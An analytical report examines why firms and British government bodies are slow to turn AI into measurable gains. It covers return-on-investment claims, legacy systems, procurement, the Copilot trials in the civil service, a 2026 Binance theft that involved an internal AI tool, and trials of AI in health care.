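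Castellacci doesn't give the cost or how long the project took, the facts another firm would most want to know. Suppose a consultant costs KPMG $80 an hour and works 220 days a year. The ninety minutes a day that consultants reported saving would then be worth about $26,000 a year per consultant, and a $5 million project would pay for itself within a year if 190 consultants used it. If they turned only a quarter of the saved time into useful work, it would take about 760 consultants. If clients pay by the day, faster work could reduce revenue until KPMG changes how it charges.

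### Savings that never reach the accounts

A finance director can see what a firm spends on AI in a single bill, but has to take the benefit on trust because it is spread across thousands of employees who each save ten minutes at a time. The Information quoted Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the data company Snowflake, saying that he was "absolutely" worried about what his teams were spending on AI.

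Castellacci expects returns to be easiest to demonstrate when AI cuts costs, harder when it is meant to win customers, and hardest when it supports research. Firms may therefore fund the uses whose returns they can measure. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues from MIT's NANDA project, examined how companies use generative AI. According to BigDATAwire, it found that around 70% of budgets went to sales and marketing, where results are easier to count, although back-office work often gave better returns.

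Many employees use AI at work without waiting for their firm to adopt it. Challapally and colleagues found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, while staff at over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work, according to the magazine Fortune (2025). The sample was small and drawn partly from conference audiences, so the true gap may be narrower. Still, Census Bureau data show a similar pattern, with more American firms reporting that workers use AI in their tasks than reporting that they use it in a business function.

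An employee who uses AI to write a report in one hour instead of three has little reason to tell anyone, because her manager might give her more work or forbid the tool. Her colleagues then never learn the method, and the firm can't redesign a process around a method it doesn't know about. The firm may also lose control of confidential records that she pasted into a private account. If a firm bans such tools without offering a good alternative, employees will probably hide their use rather than stop.

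### Managers, lawyers and security officers

A redesign that lets 40 people do the work of 100 is good for the firm but bad for the manager of the 100, whose pay and standing often depend on the size of her team. The firm needs her help to change the process because she knows it best. She can delay the change without refusing it, by asking for another pilot or pointing to the hard cases that every process has.

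The evidence that managers stall projects to protect their staff is indirect, since few would admit it in a survey. One hint is that among the S&P 500 companies discussed earlier, non-technology firms with deeply embedded AI had about 20% more employees than expected. Redesign may be easier in a growing firm, where nobody has to lose a team, though successful firms may have more money for both redesign and staff.

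Lawyers and security officers get the blame if they approve a tool that leaks customer data, while somebody else gets the credit if the tool works. Asking for one more document is therefore the safe choice for them, even when it is the wrong one for the firm. A large firm may also slow a project by putting it through legal, privacy, security and purchasing reviews one after another.

Challapally and colleagues report that the best-performing mid-sized firms took about 90 days to get from a pilot to full use, while large firms took nine months or longer. Layers of approval may explain the difference, but large firms also have more systems to connect and more people to train, and the report doesn't separate these causes.

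### Watching the competition

A firm that can't measure its own return on AI may look at what its rivals are doing. Two experiments tested whether information about rivals changes a firm's plans.

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) asked around 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey what share of their competitors used AI or robots, then told a random half the true rate among firms of the same size and sector. On average, firms had underestimated the rate by about 25 percentage points. The information raised the share planning to use robots by 6.7 percentage points, or 18% above the baseline. It had no significant effect on plans to use AI, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

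Baumann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Italian study, repeated the exercise with about 3,300 firms in twelve countries at the end of 2025. This time they told half the firms the rate of AI investment among similar firms at home and in Germany, France and Italy combined. These firms planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the other half.

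When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect. Firms that received new information moved their beliefs about a third of the way toward it. A firm that expected 20% of its domestic rivals to invest, and then learned that 40% already had, would raise its expectation to about 27% and plan to shift roughly 4 more points of its investment into AI.

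Baumann and colleagues offer two explanations for the influence of domestic rivals. Firms may fear losing customers to them, or they may think that a firm with the same laws and language is a better guide to whether AI would work for them. The effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, which supports the competition explanation. If domestic rivals matter most, countries with few adopters could stay behind because their firms feel little pressure to start.

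The two studies may differ on AI because they measured different things. The Italian study covered whether firms would use AI at all, and 27% already did, while the later survey covered how much firms would spend. Both recorded plans, and according to UCLA Anderson Review, the Italian study did not track whether firms carried them out. A firm could also respond to its rivals by buying more licences without changing its processes. The experiments therefore help explain why firms invest in AI, but do less to explain why they fail to reorganise.

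### Do most company AI projects fail?

In August 2025 Fortune ran a headline saying that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The story, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), was based on *The GenAI Divide*, and people have cited the figure in discussions of company AI ever since.

Challapally and colleagues reported that 95% of organisations had no measurable return from generative AI, and that only 5% of companies had successfully put a custom or task-specific AI tool into use. Neither figure is the share of pilots that fail. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) re-examines the chart behind the second figure. About 20% of companies had piloted such a tool and 5% had implemented one, so roughly one in four companies that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. Among all companies, 40% had successfully implemented general-purpose chatbots.

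Other results in the report are hard to reconcile with its headline 5% success rate. BigDATAwire notes that projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for in-house projects. These rates can fit the 5% figure only if most deployed tools bring no measurable profit, which is a different problem from pilots failing.

The evidence was also thin. Challapally and colleagues reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, all in the first half of 2025. Outsiders can rarely tell a project's profit from a public announcement, and a firm in the early part of a J-curve would count as a failure. Two days after Fortune published the correct sample figures, another Fortune article (2025) gave them as 150 interviews and 350 employees.

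That article also cited the consulting firm Capgemini, which found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global, which found in 2025 that 42% of generative AI pilots were abandoned. The three figures range from 42% to 95% partly because one measures profit, one production and one abandonment.

It seems that many pilots stop before production, and that most firms had made little profit from AI by mid-2025. But a pilot is a cheap way to find out whether something works. A firm that tries ten ideas, drops nine and rebuilds its claims process around the tenth has a 90% failure rate and may have done very well. The figures are also for models that are now well over a year old.

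According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the cause Challapally and colleagues gave was that most tools didn't remember feedback or adapt to the firm's circumstances. Project NANDA develops technology for AI agents, so it had some stake in that diagnosis. But the diagnosis fits the problems with old software and scattered data, because a tool that can't reach a firm's records can hardly adapt to them.

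### The Binance theft and the cost of waiting

The connections that make AI useful to a firm can also help thieves. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's own AI tools to help take over engineers' computers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's account. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the exchange's wallets, which hold customers' money. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another engineer to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI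 tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they drained five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes, and then took others.

According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, the hackers were still removing money nearly four hours after the first theft. Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving about $3.4 billion missing.

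These accounts don't explain what the AI tool did for the hackers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the only novelty was that the victim had AI. The rest, he said, was a tampered download, a fake recruiter, stolen passwords and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Segal sells security products, but his list matches Binance's account. An assistant that can act on many engineers' machines saves them time, but anyone who gains control of it may be able to act on those machines too.

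A security officer could reasonably cite this case when a department wants to connect AI to its most sensitive systems, but delay also has risks. Binance says its AI systems blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds and 22.9 million scam attempts between early 2025 and early 2026 (OECD, *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud*, 2026). If that is even partly right, an exchange that waited for perfect security would have exposed its customers to a lot of fraud.

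The $10.5 billion figure should be discounted because it comes from Binance and counts blocked funds, which are not the same as losses prevented. The Block's headline, *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses*, equates the two. Subtracting the theft from the figure would not show whether AI was worth having, because the fraud filters and the engineers' tool were different systems. Binance could have kept the filters while giving the tool fewer permissions. After the theft, it said it would invest more in AI that detects attacks.

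A check is worth its delay if it changes what the firm does or limits the damage if something goes wrong. Restricting a tool to reading records, requiring a person to approve any payment, and testing the tool on old cases all do one or the other. Waiting five months for a two-day security review does neither, nor does getting a second legal opinion on a tool that only tidies meeting notes. A firm can save much of the time by running its reviews in parallel, and by letting a tool read data while it is still deciding what the tool may change.

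Some useful checks cost almost nothing. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He also thinks firms should promise not to punish an employee who ran dangerous code while job hunting, because reporting the mistake means admitting to the job hunt.

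## What slows adoption in government?

Old software, scattered data and cautious lawyers slow adoption in government, as they do in large firms, but departments also face some obstacles that no firm does. Britain is a good place to study these problems because its officials and Parliament have published a lot about what goes wrong.

The fullest account of what slows adoption is the *State of digital government review* (2025) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which drew on the views of more than 500 leaders at 120 public bodies. The review identified five root causes: leaders gain little by digitising services, public bodies each run their own technology, nobody measures digital performance consistently, pay and careers can't compete with those at private firms, and funding goes to new programmes rather than upkeep.

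### Retyping an online form

Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poorer British pensioners. Applicants can apply online, but caseworkers then have to re-enter their answers in several old systems. DSIT calls this a "digital veneer", a modern web page with manual work behind it.

DSIT counts a system as legacy if, for example, its supplier no longer supports it, nobody can update it, or it has become too costly or risky to keep. About 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024. The share was as high as 70% in some police forces and about 50% in some NHS trusts, which run hospitals, though the review's summary gives a single upper figure of 60–70% for both groups. These are estimates, and about 15% of the leaders surveyed couldn't say how much of their technology was legacy.

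Suppose a pensioner reports that her private pension has gone up, and the department wants an AI tool to update her case. The tool has to find her in each system, read her current award, work out the new one and enter it in all of them. An old system may offer no way for other software to request a record. The tax authority, HMRC, needs extra software to share data from its systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Changing records is riskier than reading them, because if the payment system accepts the new amount and the case record doesn't, the two will show different amounts until somebody notices.

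The department can pay engineers to connect each system, or it can use software that imitates a person typing, but that software tends to break when a screen changes. The cheapest option this year is to have the caseworker keep retyping information from one system to another.

Old systems also use up the money that could replace them. HMRC's contracts suggest that maintaining them often costs three to four times as much as maintaining modern ones. At the benefits department, NHS England and many other British bodies, upkeep takes up to 70–85% of the technology budget, compared with about 60% at leading digital firms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has repeatedly put the share at about 80% for American agencies. The US tax service still relies on programs from the 1960s.

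Estonia shows that governments can do better. It offers 99% of its services online, according to DSIT, and since 2001 its agencies have queried one another's databases through a shared exchange called X-Road. But Estonia started almost afresh after independence in 1991, with 1.3 million people and few old computers to replace. Britain can copy Estonia's design more easily than it can recreate those conditions.

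AI may help to remove this obstacle. DSIT and the environment department tested AI tools for repairing old code. DSIT said the tools did nine months of work in four weeks, according to *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) on Beyond the Vote, a website that summarises parliamentary documents. The environment department's staff then continued without DSIT's help, and four more public bodies began pilots. This is DSIT's own account of one trial, and repairing code is only part of the job. Somebody still has to move the records, check that payments are correct and retrain staff. Even so, the trial is evidence against the view that better models do little to remove the obstacles to using them.

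### Money for building but not for running

The British Treasury gives departments separate budgets for investment and day-to-day costs, and many officials say investment money is easier to get. But software has shifted from one-off purchases to monthly subscriptions, which count as day-to-day costs. In the 2020 and 2021 spending reviews, day-to-day money made up less than half of new digital funding, against a benchmark of 78% from the research firm Gartner. A ministry might therefore find it easier to get £10 million to build an AI tool than £1 million a year to keep it working.

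Governments also tend to divert money meant for replacing old systems. Half of the leaders in DSIT's survey said this happened often. The agency that licenses drivers and vehicles postponed work on one of its riskiest systems to pay for an urgent change in the law. An NHS leader told DSIT that each year's reshuffle of priorities postpones the "fix the stack" work in favour of what ministers want. Ministers get more public credit for announcing a new service than for preventing a breakdown. American agencies had much the same problem, so Congress set up a special fund for modernising technology in 2017.

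The Treasury also wants a clear case that a new AI project's benefits will exceed its costs, but only 8% of the government's AI projects show measurable benefits and only 16% show forecast costs. Some of the projects without these figures probably aren't worth doing. For others, departments can't produce the figures until they have tried the project, but they have to set out full costs and requirements before they get the money to try it.

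### Too few engineers and too little reward

A technical architect, who designs how systems fit together, earns about 35% less in the British civil service than in a private firm, a gap of £30,000 a year. About half of the government's digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024. Limits on headcount also push departments towards contractors, who cost an average of £182,000 a year, against £61,000 for a permanent employee. Contractors make up 18% of the digital workforce but about 40% of its cost.

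The comparison is a little unfair, since contractors may do harder jobs and a department can let them go when a project ends. But if the government raised the average cost of its permanent staff by the whole £30,000, each would still cost half as much as a contractor. The pay limits seem to cost the government more than they save, and contractors take their knowledge of the old systems when they leave.

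The United States has a similar problem, because the law caps most federal salaries at a little under $200,000, far below what AI companies pay experienced engineers. In March 2025 the government also closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies.

Senior officials have little reason to fix any of this. DSIT found that leaders are not "paid, promoted, or valued" for digitising services or reducing risk. Only four central departments had a digital leader on their executive committee.

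### Separate buyers, separate data

Each of the NHS's 209 hospital and specialist care bodies buys its own computing infrastructure, and about 320 local councils mostly negotiate their own contracts, so an AI supplier has to persuade them one at a time. Each body also makes its own decisions on security and data protection, so a tool approved by one hospital may need approval again at the next. Germany is even more fragmented, with 16 states and around 11,000 municipalities. A 2017 law required them to put about 575 services online by the end of 2022, and they missed the deadline by a wide margin.

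Joint buying is slow too. The British government planned to finish a national purchase of cloud computing by December 2025 but has postponed it to April 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

Data stay separate partly because of who pays for sharing them. Civil Service World's *Ministers reject MPs’ proposals on cross-department data sharing* reports a parliamentary committee's finding that the department that collects the data often bears the cost of sharing, while other departments get most of the benefit. Officials also fear blame if shared records turn out to be wrong, and they reasonably worry that one large store of salaries, addresses and immigration records would attract fraudsters. American law makes agencies sign formal agreements before they match certain personal records, because Congress didn't want the government to combine files on its citizens too easily.

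But departments can share data for one narrow purpose without pooling everything. British police officers can now fetch a driver's licence photo on a handheld device at the roadside, through a link between the Home Office and the licensing agency. The link is used by 41 forces for this one purpose, and DSIT credits it with saving over 500,000 police hours. A benefits office could check a claimant's payslip with the tax authority in the same way.

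### Buying a frontier model

British departments buy most of their technology through frameworks, which are lists of suppliers and terms that a central team has already settled through a competition. Joe Hill, director of strategy at the think tank Re:State, examined four of the main frameworks in *Why we need a Scaling State* (2026) and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are on none of them. The government signed agreements with all three companies in 2025, but under their terms these don't affect later purchasing decisions.

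A department can also use the companies' models through a cloud contract it already has, such as one with Amazon. Civil servants told Re:State that their purchasing teams aren't sure this is allowed, because buying one company's AI through another might count as a new purchase. Those teams tend to expect a long competition, although the law now permits quicker ones. Officials also don't want to be responsible for tying the department to the wrong supplier.

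The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, describes Microsoft's Copilot as the main approved tool in central government (*Good practice guide for organisations using AI*, 2026), and a few departments have approved ChatGPT Enterprise. Hill's conclusion that a purchasing team in a mid-sized department has "nowhere to go" is therefore too strong. Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI projects to governments, supported Re:State's research. A ministry that wants to compare the leading models on its own case files and buy the best one still has no obvious way to do it. American agencies had central deals with all three companies in the same year, so the difficulty comes from Britain's purchasing arrangements and not from being a government.

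Purchasing teams are right to consider that buying quickly can make government dependent on a few large technology suppliers. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists this dependence among its four barriers to digital government, and the committee thinks ministers are too comfortable with it. Councils already face it in children's social care, where three main suppliers sell the software and a council typically keeps the same system for ten years.

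In a 2025 Re:State survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools that their department hadn't provided, which is about 18% of everyone surveyed. As in large firms, the department then learns nothing from what these staff have worked out about using AI.

### Why pilots rarely spread

The National Audit Office surveyed 87 British public bodies for a March 2024 report and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses, while 70% were piloting or planning it. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question officials about public spending, reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that it had found few examples of AI working at scale. It also found that the government had no systematic way of collecting lessons from its pilots, so one department could spend money learning what another already knew.

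A pilot avoids most of the obstacles that stop a full service. A small team can choose willing staff, clean a few thousand records by hand and work outside the old systems. To serve a whole department, the tool has to connect to those systems, get its running costs funded from a budget built for projects, and pass reviews that the pilot could skip. Officials also know how often large projects go wrong. The government gave only 9% of its major technology programmes its top rating for likely success, and technology programmes were 60% more likely than others to get the lowest rating.

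Hill describes two ways departments introduce AI and thinks both fall short. If a central team picks the uses, it tends to produce more and more pilots. If every official gets a chatbot, individuals may save time, but the department doesn't benefit because staffing and procedures stay the same. Results from civil service trials of Copilot ranged from 26 minutes saved a day to no conclusive gain. The National Audit Office says that a few minutes saved on each of many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time, and that speeding up one step doesn't help much if the work then waits for approval.

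Re:State proposes instead to put centrally funded technical teams inside departments. The teams would choose a problem, test a tool and get more money as they showed results. Ministers have tried this only on a small scale, through a fellowship programme run from the prime minister's office.

Organisations around the world have adopted the justice ministry's Splink, a free tool that matches records belonging to the same person. Like the roadside photo check, it does one job that many bodies need done in the same way. A tool for deciding benefit claims is much harder to pass on because it has to fit each office's rules and records.

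### What no firm has to face

A benefits office has no competitors, so unlike a firm, it doesn't lose customers when it falls behind. Baumann and colleagues found that firms planned to spend more on AI when they learned that domestic competitors were investing. Satisfaction with British public services fell from 79% to 68% in a decade, but no department went out of business. Hill thinks this lack of competition makes government a slow follower that adopts technology mainly to cut costs.

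Lack of competition can't be the whole explanation, since Estonia's government has no competitors either. The lack of competition also makes it easier to share AI tools, because one council can give a good tool to 300 others and lose nothing, while a firm wants to keep its tool from rivals. Governments could therefore spread what works faster than an industry can, if somebody had the job of doing it.

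Public bodies also have legal duties that most firms don't. Officials often have to give reasons for a decision that goes against someone, and a language model can write a plausible reason that isn't the real cause of its output. British public bodies must also consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and ages, among other groups. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that people often don't know an AI system has affected them, which makes it hard to complain. It cites the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. German administrative law allows a fully automated decision only where legislation permits it and an official would have had no discretion. American agencies usually have to explain their decisions so that a court can review them.

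The people who suffer from a government's mistakes usually can't go elsewhere. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers for theft and false accounting because its Horizon software showed losses that had never happened. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in a campaign that falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. None of these systems was a language model, but in each case officials trusted the computer over the accused person's account.

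Delaying adoption out of caution can also harm people. Suppose caseworkers get 3% of 4,000 monthly claims wrong and an AI tool would get 1% wrong. The tool would harm 40 people a month instead of 120, and the other 80 would get their money sooner. But the tool may fail the same kind of claimant every time, such as people with two surnames, whereas caseworkers' mistakes vary and a colleague may catch them. An office can't see this pattern in its average error rate, so it has to check the errors group by group and give claimants a quick appeal to a person. This takes some staff time but not years.

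### What Parliament asked for

When the Public Accounts Committee made its recommendations in March 2025, 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk old systems still had no money for repair or replacement. The committee also wanted more openness, because public bodies had published only 33 records of the algorithms they used. The government accepted every recommendation and set target dates in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). The table compares some of those dates with the position in May 2026, as summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

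| Recommendation | First target | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost, and the cost of leaving them | January 2026 | Moved to autumn 2026 |
| Track the money set aside for replacing them | January 2026 | Moved to autumn 2026 |
| Explain how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | Sent on 11 May |
| Set out how government will buy AI | January 2026 | Moved to September 2026 |
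| Consider reporting on AI progress in annual accounts | June 2026 | Moved to December 2026 |

Most of these tasks produce a plan, a measure or a letter, so meeting every deadline would not by itself have given caseworkers a working tool. Some practical changes did follow. The Treasury and the Government Digital Service, the central digital team, began monitoring departments' spending to stop them diverting money meant for old systems, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). The government's purchasing list for AI grew to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. The skills letter, which Beyond the Vote also summarises, set a goal of raising digital, data and cyber staff from 5% to 10% of the civil service by 2030.

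DSIT and the committee also disagreed about whether DSIT knew enough to choose which old systems to fix first. DSIT said that its 2024 data left out the NHS, the police and local councils, and that a system's poor condition doesn't show how much staff time it wastes. DSIT has a point about the data, but it could have started with the few systems that caseworkers complain about most.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the official summary, the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department and the Cabinet Office became responsible for AI adoption in the civil service. This undid much of a merger the committee had welcomed the year before. The Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister and may have more influence over other departments. But the digital service struggled to change other departments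 when it was in the Cabinet Office before, as Dunlop points out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, for the Institute for Government.

As of October, the government still couldn't publish yearly figures for its digital spending because its financial systems don't allow it, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government promised a plan by the end of the year for setting up a taskforce on old systems.

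## What has AI done so far in public services?

Much of the published evidence on AI in government concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that puts a language model inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It can draft a letter, summarise a meeting or search a user's own files. British officials began testing it on a large scale in autumn 2024, and three evaluations reported quite different main findings.

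| | Government Digital Service | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 in twelve public bodies | 3,549, all for head-office staff | 1,000 |
| Who got them | A spread of staff across departments | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random |
| Answers | 7,115 | 1,716 users, 2,535 non-users | About 300 diaries |
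| Comparison group | None | Non-users in similar grades and business areas | Six non-users for interviews and five others for timed tasks, but none for the diaries |
| Source of time figures | Staff estimates | Staff estimates | Staff estimates and a few timed tasks |
| Headline | 26 minutes saved a day | 19 minutes saved a day | No robust evidence of higher productivity |

### Where the minutes come from

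The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) estimated that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Staff chose a band for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts calculated the average using the middle of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

People who liked Copilot were probably more likely to answer the survey. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, according to Microsoft's logs. If the inactive users saved no time, the average saving across all licences falls to about 21 minutes, even if everyone else estimated their savings correctly.

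The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) added a comparison group. Its economists asked users and non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Users reported spending about 10 minutes less than non-users, and adjusting for grade, age and type of job hardly changed the gap. When the economists then adjusted for interest in AI, the gap grew to 19 minutes. They reason that enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks than other staff without Copilot, so a plain comparison understates the benefit.

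That could be right. But the survey asked people how interested they had been in Copilot after they had used it for months, so a good experience may have led them to overstate their earlier interest. Users and non-users also differed so much in their interest that the adjusted figure probably depends heavily on a minority of reluctant users and keen non-users. A range of 10 to 19 minutes seems safer.

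The 19-minute figure is the average of separate estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. The estimates add up to 155 minutes, so users who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours, yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. The 19 minutes is therefore not a daily total, and it is not comparable with the other trial's 26 minutes, which measured something different.

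The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) defined time savings more carefully. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. If they threw the output away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost. Counting new tasks as losses is a little harsh, since they may be worth doing. Even so, using Copilot saved an average of 1.3 hours on drafting a report and 0.2 hours on an email, though it lost about half an hour each on generating images and scheduling meetings.

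Multiplying each average by the number of tasks in the diaries gives a saving of about two hours a week per person, or 25 minutes a day, almost the same as the Government Digital Service's figure. Both figures come from what staff reported, and the evaluators differed mainly in what they were willing to conclude from it. In the evaluation that used diaries, non-users who were interviewed had not noticed colleagues with Copilot becoming more productive, and the evaluators said productivity "was not a key aim", so they had collected little data on it.

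They also timed six users and five non-users doing the same tasks. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against more than 41 for non-users, and more accurately. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for non-users. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. A test on eleven people proves little, but it is the only part of the three trials in which anyone measured time. Its results conflict with the diaries on two of the four tasks, since the diaries showed time saved on data analysis and none on slides.

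All three trials used the Copilot of late 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the weak results on slides and spreadsheets probably understate what the tool can do now.

### What 26 minutes is worth

Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. The government calculated that the time saved across the trial would equal a full year's work for 1,130 people. The technology news site Verdict valued that time at about £50 million, or roughly £44,000 per working year. On those figures, Copilot frees time worth about £2,600 a year for each official. Microsoft's list price was $30 a month, so saving about three minutes a day would cover the licence.

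But a department still has to turn saved minutes into lower costs or more work done. In the imaginary benefits office from earlier in this report, 120 caseworkers who each save 26 minutes a day free up 52 hours between them, the equivalent of seven full-time staff. The office saves money only if it leaves seven posts empty as people retire and shares out their work. If it keeps everyone, it can decide about 240 more claims a month, which helps claimants if their claims are waiting for a caseworker, but not if they are waiting for payslips. A policy team of ten would find it harder to cut a post, because the same saving frees up only 0.6 of a full-time job.

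Most users at the Department for Work and Pensions said they put the time they saved into other work, often planning or projects they considered more valuable, and 65% said they felt more fulfilled. A minister told the House of Lords that about 25% of the time saved goes on well-being, according to Westminster Brief's *Civil Service*. Both uses of the time have some value, but the benefits are very hard to find in a budget.

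Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, called the 26 minutes "curiously specific" in a March 2026 letter, *AI efficiencies*. He asked how the government had allowed for the costs of licences, training, security and maintenance. The central trial did not report these costs, and the Department for Business and Trade left value for money to a later evaluation.

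### The £45 billion estimate

Ministers cite a much larger figure from DSIT's 2025 review of digital government, which estimated that full digitisation could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, equal to 4–7% of public spending. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) divides this into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. (These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.) Analysts reached the estimate by studying the civil service and scaling the result up to the whole public sector.

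AI is therefore behind much of the £36 billion estimate, but some of it comes from simplifying procedures, and nobody has published AI's share. The estimate also includes benefits that release no cash, according to a follow-up answer on Parallel Parliament, and the government declined to give a breakdown by department. By May 2026 ministers were calling it "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026).

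The trials allow a rough check of the £36 billion figure. The British public sector's pay bill is around £270 billion a year. If every public employee, including nurses, soldiers and teachers, saved 26 minutes a day, the time would be worth about £16 billion a year, less than half of the £36 billion. To reach £36 billion from staff time alone, everyone would have to save about an hour a day.

This doesn't refute the estimate, because the trials handed out a chatbot without changing the work, while the estimate assumes that government redesigns the work. Britain's Home Office did redesign work in its scheme for EU citizens who wanted to stay after Brexit. DSIT credits the scheme with automating residency checks for over 6 million people, using tax and benefits records the government already held. But a few such successes can't support a figure for the whole public sector, and there is reason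 to doubt the analysts' method. According to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, they classed 62% of the work of the most junior officials as routine and none of the work of the most senior. A machine can't necessarily do a routine task, and automating the task wouldn't necessarily reduce the department's spending.

A newer official estimate, reported in Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework*, is more modest. Analysts used a language model to identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions. They estimated benefits of £6.3 billion a year for the civil service, with £5.2 billion from productivity gains and only £1.1 billion from lower costs. At £44,000 a year for each of roughly 520,000 full-time officials, £6.3 billion would pay for more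 than a quarter of their time. On the same basis, the 26 minutes a day saved with Copilot would be worth about £1.3 billion.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and the AI company Faculty gave a higher estimate, a gain of £40 billion a year after costs from AI alone, according to Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025). Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed hype among the barriers to digital government and gave the £45 billion figure as an example. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said it lacked confidence that all public bodies could achieve the £6 billion in savings from tackling fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud 'underdeveloped', say MPs*.

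### Clinics, cash payments and classrooms

The most convincing results come from front-line services that tested AI on one narrow job. In Sweden, a randomised trial called MASAI assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

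Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which had either been missed or grown quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that saving radiologists' time harmed patients. Unlike the Copilot trials, this one measured both an outcome for the public and a saving in scarce staff time. It also took a long time, as the trial began in 2021 and the last of these figures came out in early 2026.

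Chinese hospitals adopted a far more general tool, and far faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, which let hospitals use it without sending patient records elsewhere. Within a few months, more than 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models for work that included diagnosis and treatment advice, according to researchers writing in the medical journal JAMA. They questioned in their title whether this was "too fast, too soon". They worried that the models produce plausible but false statements, and that busy doctors might trust them too readily. Authorities in Hunan province told providers not to let AI write prescriptions automatically.

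The count of 300 hospitals is evidence that open-weight models can cut the adoption lag to weeks, even in a public service with sensitive data. It does not measure how heavily each hospital used the models or whether patients got better care.

Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant that read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors. In the first weeks many clinicians ignored its most serious warnings, and the benefit grew once managers coached them. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a good result, but the clinics also published the finding that patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between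 the two groups.

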